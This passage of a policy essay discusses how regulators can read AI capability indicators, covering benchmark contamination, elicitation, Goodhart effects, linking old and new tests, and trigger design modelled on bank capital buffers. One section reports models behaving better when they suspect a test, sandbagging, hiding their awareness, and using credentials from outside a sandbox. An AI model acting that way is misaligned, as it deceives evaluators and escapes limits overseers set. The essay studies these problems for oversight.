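Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Companies can train on this data to raise their models' ratings without making the models much better for other purposes.

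Missing results are the easiest sign of selective reporting to spot. If a developer has published a score on a test for five models in a row and leaves it out for the sixth, officials should ask why. They should also rerun a sample of published tests on the version customers get. Medicine's remedy for selective reporting would work here too. Developers would register each test before running it and report every result, including those for versions they abandoned.

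### When the testers improve and the model doesn't

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and computing budget. It can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) notes that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early set of supporting software to 28.3% with a better one.

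The number of attempts a tester allows also affects the score. A model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. If a tester allows one attempt last year and ten this year, and a program picks out the successes, the same model's score rises from 10% to 65%.

When many models' scores rise suddenly on the day a tester changes its software, the rise may come from the software rather than the models. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its supporting software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and notes this beside the results. A reader who misses the note and compares scores from before and after the upgrade will confuse improvements in the software with improvements in the models.

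Testers can work out how much of a score increase came from better tools and how much from a better model by running the old model with the new tools. Suppose last year's model scored 40% with last year's tools, and this year's model scores 60% with new ones. If last year's model scores 52% with the new tools, then 12 of the 20 points came from the tools and 8 from the model.

Regulators need to take two readings of an indicator, one with the same tools and budget every time to show how models change, and another with the best tools available to show what a determined user could do today. A rule about danger should use the second reading, since criminals also get better tools.

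### When a model suspects a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results no longer show how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of ordinary situations but never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of all runs, one twenty-fifth of the real rate. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it normally would. A good test result looks much the same whether or not suspicion changed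 the model's behaviour.

Discarding the runs in which the model showed suspicion doesn't help much, because only 40 of a thousand would be left. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 7%. If it behaved well in a thousand runs without suspicion, that limit would fall to 0.3%.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that reducing a model's awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour, while increasing awareness reduced it. The size of this effect in Mythos 5.2 is unknown. Anthropic's reviewers examined the model's internals during automated audits and judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema's *Anthropic should measure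 the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

Results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside, show how hard it has become to interpret an indicator. The share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Suspicion may account for some of the fall, but probably not most of it, because Opus 5.5 showed about the same awareness of being tested as Mythos 5.1 in the audits and broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios.

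Counting how often a model says it is being tested is an unreliable way to track how often it recognizes tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An official who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

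A model that suspects its abilities are being tested could hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this by its own choice or on a person's instructions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. One sign would be much worse performance on a dangerous task than on a harmless task that needs the same skills.

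More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and Anthropic now builds some from records of real internal use. Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress its sense that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need the same access. Suppressing that sense may disturb other behaviour, so regulators should also examine records of real use, where the model has less reason to expect a test.

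### Drift and Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Britain's monetary authorities had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with inflation. When they tried to control inflation through those measures, banks and customers changed their behaviour and the link weakened.

Regulators should keep this apart from drift, in which an indicator gets worse even though nobody is aiming at it.

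| | Drift | Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Questions leak, tools improve, models outgrow the test | Companies change what they build or report because of the rule |
| When it starts | As soon as the test is in use | When a company expects duties to depend on the reading |
| Models affected | Most models of the same age | Mainly models near the threshold |
| Typical sign | Old models' scores change on retesting | Models bunch just below the threshold while other measures keep rising |
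| Remedy | Replace questions and link the series | Audits, and other indicators that carry no duties |

Regulators can easily check whether scores bunch just below a threshold. Suppose a rule starts at 150 points on a capabilities index. In the year before the rule, six models scored between 147 and 150, and five scored between 150 and 153. If twelve models score in the lower range the following year and only one in the upper range, companies are probably adjusting their models or their scores to stay below the threshold. Leaked test questions wouldn't produce a gap at exactly 150.

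A legal duty triggered by a high score can also make scores too low instead of too high, because a company near the threshold may prefer to stay below it. Checks for inflated scores, such as looking for leaked questions, won't catch a company that makes its model underperform on the test.

It is difficult to prove that a company intentionally kept an indicator below a threshold. Anthropic estimated that with Mythos 5.2 it was improving its models 1.88 times as fast as before, just under its own threshold of two. thezvi considers it plausible that the company deliberately weakened the model to stay below two, because an earlier version was better at AI research than the one it released. But Anthropic could have had other reasons for the change, and it would have gained little by staying below two, since it announced a day after the release that it had crossed the threshold.

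The best protection is to choose indicators that are hard to manipulate. Pretraining loss is a poor choice because developers can raise it without harming the product. Regulators should also track a few related indicators that have no legal consequences. If models stop improving on the regulated indicator but keep improving on the others, developers have probably learned to manipulate the regulated one.

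### Upkeep between inspections

A testing agency should keep part of every test secret and give each model both the secret and the public questions. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public set has probably seen those questions before. With 200 questions in each set and scores around 80%, a gap of more than eight points would be unlikely to occur by chance.

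Secret test questions don't stay secret forever, because testing a commercial model sends them through the developer's computers. The agency can forbid the developer from storing them, run the test on hardware the agency controls, or use each question only a few times. It can also publish retired questions so that outsiders can judge their quality.

The agency also needs anchors, which are old models that it retests regularly. An anchor's weights don't change, so if its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test or the tools must have changed. Companies withdraw old models from sale, so the agency should keep copies of open-weight models or require developers to preserve fixed versions of closed ones.

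### Linking an old test to its replacement

Statistics offices have to replace the basket of goods behind a consumer price index as people's shopping changes. They price the old and new baskets in the same month so that the index can continue from one to the other. If the index stands at 120 that month and the new basket then becomes 5% more expensive, the index rises to 126.

Testers can link two benchmarks in a similar way by running both on the same models for a few months. Using the same kind of curve as the ECI, they convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They then subtract each model's log-odds on the new test from its log-odds on the old one to find how much harder the new test is. Scaling the percentages directly can give impossible scores. If a model scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one, and its successor scores 45% on the new test, multiplying 80 by 45/20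 would give the successor an old-test score of 180%.

| Anchor model | Old test | New test | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 2.60 |
| B | 70% | 14% | 2.66 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 2.77 |
| D | 90% | 20% | 3.58 |

Models A, B and C agree fairly well, with an average difference of 2.68. Model D scores the same as C on the new test but ten points higher than C on the old test, so D may have seen the old questions. Testers should investigate, and leave D out of the link between the two tests if they confirm that it had seen them.

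The successor's 45% on the new test is −0.20 in log-odds. Adding 2.68 gives 2.48, equivalent to about 92% on the old test, so the series can continue without a break. The method assumes that scores on both tests rise equally steeply with ability, which testers can check if their anchors cover a wide range. Each link also adds some error, so a series with five links is less reliable over its whole length than over its most recent part.

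### Retiring a test

An agency should decide when to retire a test before it publishes the first result. Otherwise people will defend a familiar series after it stops working, or drop it when it shows something unwelcome. A rule could withdraw a test from official use when any of these things happens:

- the best score reaches 90% of the verified ceiling;
- an expert review finds that more than 5% of the tasks are faulty;
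- scores on public questions exceed scores on secret ones by more than chance allows for several leading models;
- the anchors' scores change and nobody can explain why within three months.

Setting the figures in advance matters more than their exact values. The agency can keep running a retired test for research, but the results should no longer count towards a legal decision.

As with the cyber ranges, the agency has to start work on the replacement early. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026, according to Lee, or about 0.12 a month in log-odds. Suppose the agency plans to retire the test at 85%, needs six months to build a successor, and wants to run both tests for three months. At the same pace, it has to start building when the best score reaches about 66%, when outsiders may still expect the test to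 be useful for years.

### Unsolved problems as tests

Problems that nobody has solved avoid several of these faults. Their answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, and the hardest ones are too hard for any expert who might write an exam. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows logically, so testers don't need to trust the model or the company.

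In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just searching for counterexamples. For a regulator, this is strong evidence of a sudden change in ability, and an exam with a maximum score could not have shown how large the change was.

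A fixed list still runs out. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would last little more than a year. They may last longer because the easier ones were probably solved first, but then the count would slow down even if AI kept improving at the same rate. Adding new problems would keep the count going but make it depend on who chose them.

Counts of successes also depend on how many attempts were made. In October 2026, OpenAI announced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to its model, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The model is unlikely to have become so much worse, so the two sets of problems probably differed in difficulty. OpenAI did not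 publish the list of problems its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can test the next model on the same problems.

Some open problems are also much less important than others. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents reported 2,616 solutions within days, many of them to questions from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that someone translated the original question correctly, and some agents proved statements other than the ones intended. Other problems were still listed as open after they had been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of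 them to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier.

For these reasons, METR (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure of progress. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on it using open problems that mathematicians have sorted by significance. Even a well-chosen set covers only mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, so results on it are weak evidence of AI's judgement in a hospital or a court.

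Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that treating famous problems as a benchmark could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, according to Hindustan Times. A regulator can reduce the harm by counting solutions to problems people are already working on and not offering prizes for more solutions.

If a regulator runs its own test, it should give the same new batch of problems to several models on the same day, with equal computing budgets, and publish the failures as well as the solutions. Each solved problem gives a fair comparison only once, because its solution may enter later models' training data.

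## Deciding when a reading should change a rule

Officials who trust an indicator still have to decide which readings call for action, and what that action should be. If they wait for a worrying reading before deciding, companies with something to lose will argue that it is an exception. Agreeing on a trigger in advance limits that argument, but the right level is hard to choose. Rules take so long to change that a trigger set at the level where danger begins would lead to action much too late. Dangerous changes are also rare, so most alarms will be false even if the indicator is fairly accurate.

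### What an alarm should start

| Response | What officials do | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Closer look | Check the reading, question the developer, rerun a test | A few weeks of staff time |
| Formal review | Consult, decide whether the rule still fits, publish reasons by a deadline | Months of staff time; uncertainty for companies |
| New duty | Require something of companies, such as testing before release | Compliance costs, delayed products, fewer small competitors |

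The evidence needed to change a rule should depend on the kind of rule, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. Safety measures should respond to a demonstrated ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but only if the government has already built the means to provide it, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

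Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make governments rethink their plans: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard to apply. In Anthropic's index, Claude did large parts of the task in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development work but "led" only 26% of it. Depending on what "substantially automating" means, Anthropic had either met the second condition long ago or was halfway to it. A trigger therefore needs a named measure and a scoring rule as well as a number.

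### How far below the danger level to set it

An indicator keeps rising while officials write the rule. If it doubles at a steady rate, the trigger has to sit at:

trigger = danger level / 2<sup>delay / doubling time</sup>

Suppose lawmakers want a rule in force before AI agents reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The table shows how much the horizon grows during the delay, and therefore the horizon at which the trigger must be set.

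| Time needed to make the rule | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Trigger | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 92 hours | 2.8-fold | 59 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 51 hours | 8-fold | 21 hours |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 15.5 hours | 64-fold | 2.6 hours |

If the process took two years and progress followed the faster pace, officials would have had to start when models could handle 2.6-hour tasks. GPT-5 passed that point in August 2025, when a month of unsupervised work still seemed remote. Few governments would begin writing a strict rule on that evidence.

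Underestimating the pace can also make a rule late. If officials plan for a doubling every seven months, they set the trigger at 15.5 hours. If the horizon actually doubles every four months, it grows from there to 167 hours in under 14 months, and the rule arrives ten months late. Infrequent readings add to the delay. At the faster pace, an indicator grows eightfold between yearly readings but only 1.7-fold between quarterly ones.

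Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds a steady number of points each year, so officials can set a trigger by starting from the danger level and subtracting the points they expect models to gain while the rule is being changed. If scores rise 12 points a year and changing the rule takes two years, the trigger needs to be 24 points below the danger level.

Lawmakers can avoid imposing costs so early by separating the slow part of rule-making from the expensive part. Suppose drafting and consultation take 18 months, and bringing a finished rule into force takes six. At the slower pace, the government would start drafting when the horizon reached 15.5 hours, and start bringing the rule into force when it reached 92 hours. If progress stalled at 50 hours, the government would have wasted some drafting work, but companies would have paid nothing.

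Both triggers work only if the instrument can measure them reliably. In May 2026 METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable, so the 92-hour trigger would have been useless until METR had harder tasks.

### What forecasts can add

With a forecast, officials can base a trigger on a date instead of a level. They start work once the time left before the forecast date is shorter than the time they need to make the rule.

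Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), for example, predicted that AI agents would match experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A regulator that needed two years to make a rule and planned around the central estimate should have started at once, because that date was only 22 months away. One that planned around the end of the interval would have waited until 2031. The choice of date within the interval matters more than the forecast itself, and it depends on whether acting late would be worse than acting early.

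Forecasts of AI abilities have often been too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and people with proven forecasting records underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the forecasters kept guessing too low. More recently, AISI wrongly predicted that its hardest cyber range would outlast 2026.

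Forecasts of AI progress can be too high as well as too low. Apollo Research forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, and some of its researchers thought this too cautious. The best score was still 80.9% in February 2026, but because some of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, no agent could have reached 87% legitimately.

An agency can improve its forecasts by asking several groups for dated predictions about the next 6 to 24 months and scoring their accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015 identified people and methods that did much better than the baseline. They also recommend conditional questions, such as how a trend would change under a different policy, because a bare probability doesn't help an official choose between policies.

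### Why two alarms in three may be false

Suppose a dangerous change happens in 10% of quarters, and an indicator fires in 90% of those quarters and 20% of the others. Over 100 quarters, it would fire in 9 of the 10 quarters with a dangerous change and 18 of the 90 without one. Only 9 of the 27 alarms, or one in three, would be real.

The indicator is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 33%, and silence lowers it to 1.4%, since only one of the 73 silent quarters is dangerous. But at a one-in-three chance, a response is justified only if it would prevent harm worth more than three times its cost when the danger is real. A closer look that costs €100,000 easily meets that condition. A testing duty that costs companies €500 million would have to prevent more than €1.5 billion of harm, and officials would need to defend that estimate. A single alarm of this quality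 can therefore justify questions, extra tests and perhaps a formal review, but rarely a heavy new duty, unless the danger is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the cost.

A second indicator improves the odds considerably. The table is based on the assumptions that the second indicator is as good as the first and that their errors are independent.

| When officials raise the alarm | Dangerous quarters caught, out of 10 | False alarms in 90 quiet quarters | Share of alarms that are real |
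|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Both fire | 8.1 | 3.6 | 69% |
| At least one of the two fires | 9.9 | 32.4 | 23% |

Officials can use the last two rows for different purposes. They can start a closer look when either indicator raises an alarm, since a closer look takes few resources and should miss as little as possible. They can wait to impose a new duty until both indicators have raised an alarm.

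The independence assumption matters. If the second indicator fires in half of the first one's false alarms instead of a fifth, the share of joint alarms that are real falls from 69% to 47%. The ECI and METR's time horizon would be a weak pair because both depend heavily on programming tasks, and a flaw in those tasks could distort both. A test of hacking ability and a rate of real break-ins would be a better pair because they are more likely to fail for different reasons.

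Economists have studied the same trade-off in warnings of banking crises. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, examined how far a country's total private debt, as a share of its economy, was above its long-term trend. In Britain, a threshold of 9 percentage points would have signalled the crises of 1991 and 2007, along with some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 points would have missed the 2007 crisis. For their sample of countries, they chose thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises with the fewest false alarms per correct alarm. Adding property prices as a second indicator improved the results.

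### Automatic or discretionary: the bank buffer

The debt measure that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, called the credit gap, also guides a real rule. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, created a buffer of extra capital that banks build up during credit booms and can use in a downturn. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts the credit gap into a suggested buffer, measured as a share of the bank's assets after weighting them for risk:

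buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and stays at 2.5% when the gap is above 10. In between it rises gradually, so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. A false alarm just above the lower threshold therefore costs banks very little, which meant the Committee could set that threshold low. It wanted the gap to pass 2 points at least two to three years before a crisis, since banks get up to a year to raise the capital.

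The Committee's British figures show how this would have worked before the crisis that began in the third quarter of 2007.

| Quarter | Credit gap, percentage points | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2004 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Q3 2004 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q1 2006 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Q3 2006 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Q3 2007 | 14.0 | 2.5% |

With a year's notice, the full buffer would have taken effect just as the crisis began. But the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by studying past crises, including this one, so the success is less impressive than it looks. The gap also missed some crises that came from abroad. Germany's was about 11 points below trend in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007.

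The Committee therefore told supervisors to use judgement and explain their decisions. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, compared 33 countries and found that decisions seldom matched the formula. Britain, Ireland, Denmark and several others required a buffer although their credit gaps were far below zero. This was partly because the calculated trend is too high after a long boom, which can keep the gap negative for years. Sweden, France and others set lower buffers than the formula suggested. An automatic rule would have left some countries with no buffer when the Covid-19 pandemic arrived. Almost all the countries that had a buffer cut it within months, many to zero.

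No credit indicator could have predicted a pandemic. The buffer was useful because supervisors had a legal power they could use quickly and had already required banks to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that have adopted, or are adopting, a buffer for ordinary times as well as booms. They do so partly because they can't be sure of identifying risks in time. Hong Kong had to amend its law in 2023 because the old version allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive. Even a correct warning might have led to too weak a response, since the same document cites analysis suggesting that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007, well above the formula's maximum.

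Lawmakers could apply this experience to AI by keeping some modest duties, such as incident reporting, always in force and by not making action depend on any single indicator. Sarma and colleagues are also wary of "trip wires" that commit a government to a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

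Unlimited discretion lets officials ignore an inconvenient reading. The safest part to automate is the obligation to respond. Once a reading reaches the trigger level, officials must open a review and publish a decision by a fixed date, even if they decide to do nothing.

### How to loosen a rule again

Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase in their required capital buffer, but a cut takes effect immediately because they need the capital as soon as a crisis begins. AI rules have no obvious equivalent to this need for immediate loosening. If regulators wrongly remove a safeguard, the mistake could be hard to reverse, since developers may release models in the meantime that nobody can withdraw.

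Hungary's conditions for gradually lowering its buffer are a better model. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer explain that Hungary worries about mistaking a pause for the end of a boom, because raising the buffer again takes a year. Before a reduction, credit growth must have fallen for three quarters in a row, the buffer rate must not have risen in any of the last four quarters, and a separate index of financial stress must have stayed below its threshold for three months. The formula must also have pointed to a lower buffer a year earlier.

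Regulators can also set a lower threshold for removing a duty than for imposing it. Suppose a duty applies when agents cause more than four incidents per million tasks and ends when they cause fewer. With successive readings of 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 and 4.2, companies would gain and lose the duty every few months. If the duty ended only after four quarters below two, such small fluctuations wouldn't remove it.

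AI abilities rarely fall, so officials need other reasons to loosen a rule based on an ability, such as improved defences or better evidence that they overestimated the danger. If several large laboratory trials found that AI still gave beginners no significant help with biology, it would be hard to defend a testing duty based on the fear that it would. Officials should recheck the indicator before loosening a rule, because a low reading may mean only that a test has stopped working or that models have learned to recognise it.

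### Five-yearly reviews of air quality

Lawmakers can also require a review on a fixed date, whatever the indicators show. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had committed in advance to reconsidering their rules and made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the purpose. Only five of the 32 federal initiatives they examined qualified. Six of the others had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place.

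Air quality regulation is the strongest example. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard.

The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It also changed what it measured. Its early rules on airborne particles covered everything from visible smoke down to the smallest particles. When studies found that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, the EPA switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit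 for those under 2.5. An AI regulator would make a similar change if it moved from measuring training compute to testing finished models.

The reviews also led to better evidence. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme on particles, timed to inform the next reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that few people fund research on a question the government has settled for good, whereas a scheduled review gives researchers a date by which their results could matter.

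Five years would be much too long for AI, because an indicator that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in that time. The legal deadline is still worth copying, because outsiders could enforce it in court. California's yearly recommendation has a deadline, but the legislature doesn't have to act on the recommendation. McCray and colleagues found the same weakness at the US highway safety agency. The agency published studies of its past rules, but staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

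### How much evidence to require first

Both precedents drew on decades of data. AI regulators have much less, and researchers disagree about how much to wait for. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) call for "thoughtful, evidence-based policy development" and warn that political processes don't produce it by default. The group of 20 includes both supporters and critics of earlier AI bills.

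People can use the phrase "evidence-based policy" to argue for delay. Transformer observed in 2024 that many of those demanding evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed California's SB 1047. They implied that lawmakers should not act on such risks until there was evidence of them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of some risks, and that similar rhetoric appeared in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They add that the evidence the AI community produces is biased. They think regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

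Acting early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and may prevent useful research. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, so these losses are easy to overlook.

The false-alarm calculation settles part of this dispute. The standard of proof should depend on what the government wants to do. Asking a developer for its incident rate places little burden on it, so weak evidence is enough to justify the request, and the answers provide some of the stronger evidence needed to justify a heavier duty. The calculation can't settle how to treat a disaster that has never happened, because nobody knows its probability or has tested an indicator against it. People who disagree about that risk will still disagree about where to set the trigger.

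### Stable rules and company influence

Frequent changes cause problems even when each one is an improvement. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to force a company to obey a rule that the government may soon drop. They also speculate that companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing and upsets their plans. Agencies worry about looking weak if they reverse themselves, and many can't afford to re-examine old rules. In every case the researchers found, someone outside the agency had imposed the reviews.

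Regulators can make rule changes more predictable by setting when they may happen and how much notice companies get. A developer that plans its training runs months ahead might reasonably want six months' notice. But that would extend a 24-month process to 30 months. An indicator that doubles every seven months would grow almost twentyfold in that time, instead of elevenfold. Regulators can therefore grant notice most easily for changes that relax a rule or correct its paperwork, and least easily for those that respond to a new danger.

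Companies also influence the criteria used to regulate them. They know the most about the tests, own the models and can pay for research that agencies can't afford. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Companies can also exert influence openly and sincerely, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their competing proposals on limits for pretraining loss, but a regulator that relies on either company's measure still lets that company help write the rule.

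The five programmes that McCray and colleagues found all protect against this by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules. After cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board fully independent. FAA staff still help with investigations, but they can't take part when the board decides the probable cause. By the time of the study, the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out over 80% of them.

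AI companies could have a similar role. Their engineers would supply data and explain the results, while people with no financial tie to the companies decided whether a trigger had been met.

### A monitoring plan for the EU's compute threshold

The Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but no rule requires it to consider a change when an indicator reaches a given level. The plan below would add that requirement. Its figures are starting points that officials should adjust with experience.

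| Indicator | Frequency | Trigger | Who takes the reading | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models above the threshold | Monthly, from developers' notices and outside estimates | More than 20 | AI Office | Check whether the threshold is too low |
| Ability of models below the threshold | Quarterly | One scores within five ECI points of the best model above it | AI Office, using some tests of its own | Check whether the threshold is too high |
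| Hacking ability of the strongest models below the threshold | At each release | A model completes half the steps of a cyber range | Independent testers | Consider designating that model at once |
| Serious incidents involving models below the threshold | Monthly, from national authorities, victims and the press | Any incident that a developer above the threshold would have to report | National authorities | Question the developer |
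| Time since the last review | Continuous | 12 months | Scientific panel | Formal review |

The AI Office would finish each closer look within 30 days. If a trigger was still met at the next quarterly reading, or if two were met in the same quarter, the scientific panel would check the data and say publicly whether the conditions for a formal review had been met. The Commission would then have 90 days to change the threshold, add another indicator, or publish its reasons for leaving the rule alone. Companies could comment at each stage but would have no vote. If a developer refused to supply a reading, officials would count the missing figure as a met trigger, so that no developer could avoid a review by withholding data.

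The first two triggers call for opposite changes to the compute threshold, so if both fire together, moving it in either direction makes one problem worse. In that case, training compute no longer separates the models that lawmakers care about from the rest, and the Commission should use its power to add benchmarks to the presumption.

Four indicators produce more false alarms than one. If each fires in 20% of quiet quarters and the false alarms are independent, at least one will fire in 59% of quiet quarters, and the AI Office will spend much of its time on closer looks that find nothing. If each fires in only 5%, the share falls to 19%, or less than one false alarm a year on average. After the first year, officials should compare the alarms with what they found and move the triggers that fired too often. They should announce any change before the next reading, so that nobody can suspect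 them of moving a trigger to avoid a result.

A change to the threshold would take 13 to 16 months from the first alarm: one month for the closer look, three for the review, perhaps six for drafting, and three to six for Parliament and the Council to object. That is too slow for a dangerous model, so under the plan a bad result on the cyber range leads straight to designation. The delay matters less for the comparison between models above and below the threshold, because both groups improve in the meantime. If the leaders gain 12 points a year and the best models below the threshold gain 15, the gap closes by only three or four points before the new rule applies.

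In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier commented on DeepSeek and on the number of models past the threshold. His remarks were reason enough to check the first two triggers. Officials would have had to rely on outside estimates, since developers' duty to notify began only that August. If both triggers had fired in early May 2025, the Commission would have had to publish a decision by early September, and a revised rule could have taken effect between June and September 2026.
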